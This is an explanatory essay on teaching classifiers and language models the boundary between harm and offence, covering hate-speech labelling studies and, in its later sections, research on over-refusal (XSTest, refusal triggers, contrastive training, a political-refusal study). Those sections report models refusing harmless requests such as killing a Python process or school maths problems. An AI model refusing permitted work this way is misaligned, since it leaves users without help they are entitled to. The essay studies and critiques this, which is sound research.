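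The researchers trained a logistic regression on word sequences, parts of speech, sentiment and similar features. Its overall F1 score was 0.90, but its precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. For every 100 hateful tweets, it caught 61 and wrongly flagged about 78 non-hateful tweets. It flagged only about 5% of the merely offensive tweets as hate speech, but these outnumbered the hateful ones 15 to 1. The researchers used the final model to label the same tweets they had trained it on, so it might do worse on new ones.

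Many of the classifier's mistakes show how heavily it relied on particular words. It labelled a tweet with no slurs as neither hateful nor offensive, although the tweet said that anyone who wasn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had no right to be alive in the United States. It flagged rap lyrics and everyday conversation because they contained several slurs. It also flagged a gay man's praise for an openly queer actor, and BERT detectors made the same kind of mistake on HateCheck three years later.

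Some of these words are almost a minimal pair. Davidson and colleagues cite a finding that people label tweets as hate speech more often when the tweets contain one spelling of an anti-Black slur than when they contain a variant that some Black Americans use in everyday conversation. The spellings differ only in their endings, but they suggest different speakers and different relationships with the listener. A classifier could learn the spelling and still fail to recognise hatred expressed without either word. Information about the author might help, but the researchers note that it is often missing or unreliable on social media.

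The workers also made mistakes, such as labelling a tweet as hate speech when its writer was complaining that nobody was boycotting the "racist" name of the Redskins football team. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the workers skimmed such tweets, and cite earlier findings that amateurs are often unreliable at identifying abuse.

The workers' treatment of sexism is harder to explain as carelessness. They tended to label racist and homophobic terms as hateful but terms that degrade women as merely offensive, although the definition covers insults to any targeted group. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to social bias. They don't report how men and women labelled the tweets, so we can't tell from their data whether the workers' own identities affected their judgement. Either way, the classifier would learn the workers' boundary rather than the definition's.

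### Passing a concept from one model to another

A written rule might convey a boundary that examples can't. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model could recover another model's rule from that model's labels. They used 1,270 criteria for judging writing, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise.

One model applies a criterion to a set of texts and labels each yes or no. A second model is given the texts and labels and writes a criterion that would produce those labels. The researchers then apply both criteria to new texts and compare the labels using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one set of labels reduces uncertainty about the other. For yes/no labels, it ranges from 0 bits, when the two sets are unrelated, to at most 1 bit.

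This method doesn't need human labels, but both models can end up using the same wrong rule. If the first model labels long texts as offensive, the second can recover that rule and get a high score.

The researchers tested 14 models with between 1.2 and 73 billion parameters and estimated how recovery would change with more capable models. Their standard for success was how well the best models recovered simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. Recovery had already reached this standard for 321 criteria and was still rising for another 884. For the remaining 65, it levelled off below the standard, and GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, didn't reach it on any of them.

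The 65 criteria that levelled off were more likely than the others to depend on identity and social groups, for example on a community's in-jokes, but only 23% of them (about 15) did.

Adding examples to the rule barely helped. In a test of 449 criteria, the researchers added two texts labelled yes and two labelled no. Recovery rose by 0.006 bits with the two larger models and fell slightly with three smaller ones. Only four criteria improved by more than the expected noise with both larger models, about as many as chance would produce. (The researchers describe all 449 criteria as having levelled off, but only 65 of the full 1,270 had.) They chose the examples at random, so the test doesn't show how much matched pairs would help.

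People often agree about the concepts the models failed on. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 criteria, and people agreed moderately or highly on 28 of these (76%). One study of dark-humour memes measured agreement of 0.72 out of 1 about whom a meme targets. The researchers found no studies for the remaining 28 of the 65 criteria, so the 76% may not apply to them.

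Human agreement also didn't predict the models' success. Among the criteria on which models had reached the standard or were still improving, 679 had studies of human agreement, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those. For example, agreement was only 0.21 on whether a news text is balanced and free from bias.

These results don't show that models can't learn the boundary between harm and offence, because the criteria came from areas such as humour, fiction, peer review and patents, not from moderation or law. Like the criteria that levelled off, offence depends on audiences and social conventions. But whether a remark led to someone losing their home is a matter of fact, and a model that lacks that information has to be given it, because a better description of harm won't supply it.

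### Adding context, questions and reasons

A pair of examples can include the missing information. Suppose a landlord tells two applicants, "We don't want your sort here", but turns down one and lets the flat to the other. Both have grounds for offence, but only the first is harmed by losing the flat. The words and the speaker are the same, so a learner can attribute the different labels to the outcome.

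Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose a similar method for teaching AI systems an organisation's unwritten exceptions. They pair a case where a rule worked with one where it failed, and look for the single variable that explains the difference. If several variables differ, they split the pair into smaller ones. For example, staff might have a rule to show empathy before discussing a solution, but repeated empathy might annoy a customer who only wants a refund, so the deciding variable is what the customer needs.

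This extends Winston's requirement of a single difference to cases where nobody has chosen the relevant features in advance. Li and Zhao concede that a case described in ordinary language may have several plausible explanations, so an expert still has to choose between them. They also propose recording missing values as unknown, so that the system can ask about them. A moderator who doesn't know what the landlord did could then ask, or label the remark offensive and leave the question of harm open.

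Annotators could avoid choosing between "harm" and "offence" by judging separately whether a remark wrongs someone, sets back their interests or causes an affront. Each question has its own contrasting pairs, and the answer to all three can be yes for the same remark. Feinberg and his critics would still disagree about whether an annoying tie wrongs anyone, but separate questions show where they disagree.

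Instead of taking the majority's answer, researchers can train a classifier on the share of annotators who chose each label. If a share q call a remark harmful and the classifier predicts a probability p, the usual loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. Suppose an edit raises the number of annotators who see harm from one in three to two in three. The majority label flips completely, but the target probability rises only from 0.33 to 0.67, so the classifier learns that both versions are disputed.

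However, three annotators give only a rough estimate. If opinion is evenly divided, three people chosen at random will all agree a quarter of the time. The shares also depend on whom the researchers ask. A larger group that shared Davidson's workers' view of sexist insults would give a more precise estimate of that view, but not a fairer one.

Annotators can also give reasons for their labels. Simester and von Hirsch describe situations in which wearing an orange tie would be offensive, such as at the birthday party of a friend who hates the colour. A learner given only the label might conclude that such ties are offensive at parties, but a learner given the reason could see that the friendship and the wearer's knowledge matter. Explanations also helped some models in the study by Spangher and colleagues. When the receiving models had about 7 billion parameters, explanations were the most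 effective kind of message for 47% of the concepts that had reached the standard or were still rising.

Annotators' reasons can also show that they would draw the boundary in different places, even when they agree on a label. Two annotators may both call the couple on the bus offensive, one because the other passengers can't easily avoid seeing them and the other because the thought of what they are doing disgusts her. If the couple were at home with the curtains drawn, only the second annotator would still call them offensive.

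## Teaching language models which requests to refuse

A company that deploys a language model can settle some disputes about a boundary by writing its own policy on what the model should refuse. It still has to teach the model that policy, usually with examples, and the model may learn to refuse requests it should answer, which is called over-refusal. For example, it might refuse to tell a programmer how to "kill a Python process", which means to stop a running program, because of the word "kill".

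### Harmless requests that sound alarming

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 safe requests, 25 of each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings, such as "coke". Others use figures of speech, or involve harmless targets such as weeds or safe settings such as video games. The researchers then made small edits to produce 200 unsafe requests, for example by changing killing a Python process to killing a person. For four of the types, each unsafe request serves as the contrast for two safe ones. The unsafe requests are needed because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

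The researchers read all the replies themselves. They counted a reply as a partial refusal if it both refused and answered. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's messages.

| Model | Safe requests, fully refused | Safe requests, partly refused | Unsafe requests, fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
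| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully or partly refused every request that was safe because of its setting, including one about building a weapon in Minecraft. Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe requests during its safety training, but they couldn't check because the training data wasn't public. These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

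Safety instructions made both Llama 2 and Mistral refuse more requests, harmful and harmless alike. Across different models, however, refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe replies to harmful ones need not trade off, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model can recognise harm. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between the two mistakes (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, a larger test, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe replies to 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of harmful ones.

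### Similar gradients

Two papers from March 2026 offer different explanations of over-refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, start from how training on one request affects the reply to another. Let g(x) be the gradient for request x, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make a refusal of x more likely. In simplified form, a small training step of size η on a toxic request x changes the chance of refusing another request x′ by

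Δ log P(refusal | x′) ≈ η × g(x′) · g(x).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning to refuse one request makes the model more likely to refuse the other. Lu and colleagues measured a related similarity on 25 toxic and 25 seemingly toxic requests. It was high before safety training and changed little during it, so they attribute the problem to the model's earlier training on general text.

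Their remedy, called DCR, adds a contrastive stage before safety training. A contrastive loss separates the model's representations of toxic requests and safe requests that only seem toxic. It is applied at a middle layer, while the later layers stay fixed. For this stage they used the 250 safe requests in XSTest and 500 toxic requests from another source. They then trained the model as usual on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic requests paired with refusals.

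XSTest's safe requests were part of the training, so four other tests of over-refusal give fairer evidence. The table shows the average share of harmless requests that each model answered on those four tests.

| Model | Usual safety training | Usual training with XSTest requests added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 78% | 88% |
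| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 82% | 92% |

Compared with the usual training, the contrastive stage raised the share of safe replies to harmful requests by nine points for the smallest model and lowered it by one or two points for the others. It also reduced general ability. For example, Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

The middle column shows that the same 250 requests helped much less as ordinary training examples. However, they made up only about 1% of that training set, whereas the contrastive stage concentrated on them. Part of the contrastive stage's advantage may therefore come from this emphasis rather than from the contrast.

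In a follow-up, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ask why a model may refuse harmless requests even when they are labelled correctly in its training data. In plots of Llama 2's representations, harmful requests and harmless requests that seem harmful looked separate in a middle layer but overlapped more in deeper ones. The gradients of harmful requests were also similar to each other, lying mostly in a few shared directions. They were closer to the gradient for refusing a seemingly harmful request than to the gradient for answering it. For each seemingly harmful request, Chen and colleagues therefore take the gradient for the correct answer, remove the part that lies in those shared directions, and train on the rest. They combine this with a contrastive loss.

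### Harmless phrases that become triggers

The other March paper, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), looks for the cause in the wording of the harmful training requests. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless phrases such as "create a video" and "can you help me". If the only training example with these phrases ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse requests because they contain them.

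Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. The researchers call these edited requests refusal triggers, and they are in effect counterfactual edits of the harmful requests. GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three increasing distances from the original. The table shows how often models refused these harmless requests before and after safety training. The Llama 3 model was a version modified to refuse very little.

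| Harmless request | Llama 3, before → after | Llama 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% → 71.4% | 22.2% → 66.9% |
| Same content, new words | 3.2% → 70.6% | 16.6% → 66.1% |
| One detail may be missing | 3.2% → 64.3% | 14.9% → 62.3% |
| Several details may be missing | 2.0% → 45.4% | 3.2% → 31.7% |

Refusals became less common as the requests got further from the training data, as the explanation predicts. But Llama 2 refused the vaguer requests less often even before safety training, so some of the decline in its refusals has another cause. Safety training raised its refusal rate by 45, 50, 47 and 29 points in the four rows, so the effect of distance is clear only for the requests furthest from the training data.

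Stronger evidence comes from training the model to answer the triggers. The next table compares this with training on about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. All figures are for Llama 3.

| Harmless training examples | Everyday requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 ordinary instructions | 57.2% | 1.4% |
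| 248 triggers | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Triggers, one detail may be missing | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Triggers, several details may be missing | 60.3% | 4.2% |

A few hundred closely matched examples prevented far more wrongful refusals than thousands of ordinary ones. The model refused 95.8% of school maths problems after training with ordinary instructions, but only 1.0% after training with the closely matched examples. Rewording these examples removed most of the benefit on everyday requests, so their closeness to the harmful examples seems to matter. The model also refused fewer harmful requests. In the paper's results, Llama 3 refused more often than it did before safety training on all five tests of harmless requests, which contradicts the paper's claim that refusals fell below that level.

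Both teams counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Röttger and colleagues had found that this method can mistake an answer for a refusal, for example when GPT-4 said it was sorry to hear about a user's dead hamster.

The two explanations are compatible, because a shared phrase is one reason two requests might have similar gradients. But they differ on which harmless examples should help. If models refuse harmless requests because of a resemblance to toxic ones that exists before safety training, any good collection of seemingly toxic requests might do. If the cause is the wording of the harmful training set, the harmless examples should match that set. Lu and colleagues' XSTest requests weren't edits of their toxic ones and still helped on four other tests, which is not what we would expect from the trigger explanation alone. However, Xue and colleagues also saw refusals on maths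 problems, which hardly resemble toxic requests, so those refusals fit shared everyday phrasing or a general tendency to refuse better. A direct test would be to train two models on harmful requests with different harmless phrases and check whether each model refuses harmless requests that contain the phrases from its own training set.

The wording of the refusals matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) kept the same 256 safety requests and changed only the replies. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe requests after training on replies with a stock refusal and a reason, but 71% after training on the reasons alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. A stock refusal is the same whatever the request, so a model can learn to produce it without using what makes the request harmful. Training on reasons that named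 the requested action led to 80% of safe requests being answered, compared with 66% for generic reasons.

### Refusing manipulation but answering political questions

In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues at the company Multiverse Computing tried to teach a model a boundary within a single topic, politics. The model was meant to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda or targeted persuasion but answer other political questions. The researchers treat this line as a deployer's choice rather than an objective fact.

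A program divided politics into subtopics and points, then wrote harmful requests in the voices of 38 personas. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, the model they were training, to write a refusal to each request, and checked the refusals with a classifier called WildGuard. After one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (19.88%) had no acceptable refusal. Dropping these could have removed the hardest cases, so the researchers retried them with firmer instructions until only 79 were left.

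Training on these refusals alone had the following effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe replies on three general tests | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| XSTest safe requests refused | 2% | 74% |

After the new training, the model refused 185 of XSTest's 250 safe requests, up from five. Nothing in the new training data contradicted the rule "refuse everything", so the near absence of unsafe replies is weak evidence that the model had learned to recognise harm.

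Another program turned harmful training requests into pairs on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful, to mark the boundary between them. In one pair, the harmless request is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one is an instruction to argue that the agency enforced the policy maliciously. The program aimed for clearly harmful requests 40% of the time, borderline ones 40% of the time and a mixture the other 20%. It rejected pairs that strayed from the subject.

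The two halves go through different losses. For a harmful request, the usual loss rewards the model for predicting the words of a refusal. For a harmless one, the loss at each word compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self:

Σ p₀(w) log [p₀(w) / p(w)],

where p₀(w) and p(w) are the probabilities that the original and the retrained model give to the next word w. The loss is zero when they agree. If the original had a 2% chance of starting a refusal and the retrained model has a 50% chance, the loss is about 0.6, counting only those two outcomes. Harmless examples thus hold the model to its earlier behaviour, including any wrongful refusals it already made.

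In the main comparison, the researchers added only the harmless requests from the pairs, about 5,000 in total, to a training set that already contained harmful political requests. They then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, or 443 fewer wrongful refusals. Refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%, or 64 fewer correct refusals.

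### How secure the result is

The main experiments used only Qwen3-8B, but the researchers repeated a similar comparison on a second model, using harmless halves whose answers WildGuard had checked.

| Refusals, without → with harmless halves | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless halves | 53.0% → 4.6% | 82.0% → 28.7% |
| Harmful halves | 90.6% → 87.8% | 85.3% → 81.0% |
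| XSTest safe requests | 13.2% → 13.2% | 18.0% → 19.2% |

The benefit appeared in both models but didn't extend to XSTest. As with edited captions and sentence pairs, training on one kind of contrast helped mainly with that kind.

The main runs used a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Repeating three training mixes with a second seed changed results by up to 6.5 points on harmless halves and 3.1 on harmful ones. The 29-point drop in wrongful refusals is far larger than this variation. The four-point drop in correct refusals is close to it, but is more credible because it appeared in both models.

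It is less clear how much the pairing itself contributed. The researchers didn't compare the harmless halves with the same number of political questions written without a harmful counterpart, which might have worked just as well. Some of their other training sets also differ in more than one way. For instance, replacing another model's answers to harmless requests with Qwen's own checked answers cut XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%, but this changed both the source of the answers and the checking.

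They also created 11,955 harmless requests with alarming words, which reduced refusals on XSTest. Ten of the 18 types of request closely match XSTest's ten types, so XSTest is hardly an independent test of this data.

WildGuard selected the refusals for training and also identified refusals in the tests, so its mistakes in recognising refusals could affect both the training data and the test results. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two automated judges largely agreed about wrongful refusals but often disagreed about unsafe replies. If that holds here, the figures for wrongful refusals are more reliable than those for unsafe replies, which came from another automated judge.

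### Whether the model learned the policy

The new pairs came from an earlier set of political requests, which covered different subtopics and wasn't controlled for length. Success on them is evidence that the model hadn't just memorised its training subjects, although the researchers didn't fully check the two sets for near-duplicates.

The study reports results for the two halves separately, but from these we can calculate a range for the share of pairs the model got entirely right. That share was between 58.9% and 67.1% before the harmless halves were added, and between 83.6% and 87.7% afterwards. These ranges don't overlap, so the model did get better at telling the halves apart.

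But the test pairs came from the same pair-writing program as the training pairs, just as the tests built from crowd workers' film reviews shared their origin with the training edits. In both pairs printed in the paper, the harmless half is a question and the harmful half is a command to argue for something. If most pairs follow this pattern, a model could pass the test by recognising the form of the request, without learning what makes persuasion manipulative. It might then refuse a pupil who wants help with a speech for a school debate.

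A stronger test would vary form and purpose separately. It could include factual requests phrased as commands, such as "Summarise the refugee policy", and requests for ordinary advocacy that the policy allows. People who know the policy but haven't seen the program's output could write the pairs, and others could label them independently. As with any contrast set, a pass still wouldn't prove that the model had learned the boundary correctly.

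Independent labels matter because the program's labels may not match a deployer's policy. For example, the test scores a refusal to condemn the Border Force as correct. Many people would consider criticism of a government agency legitimate political speech, so a civics teacher might consider that refusal a mistake.
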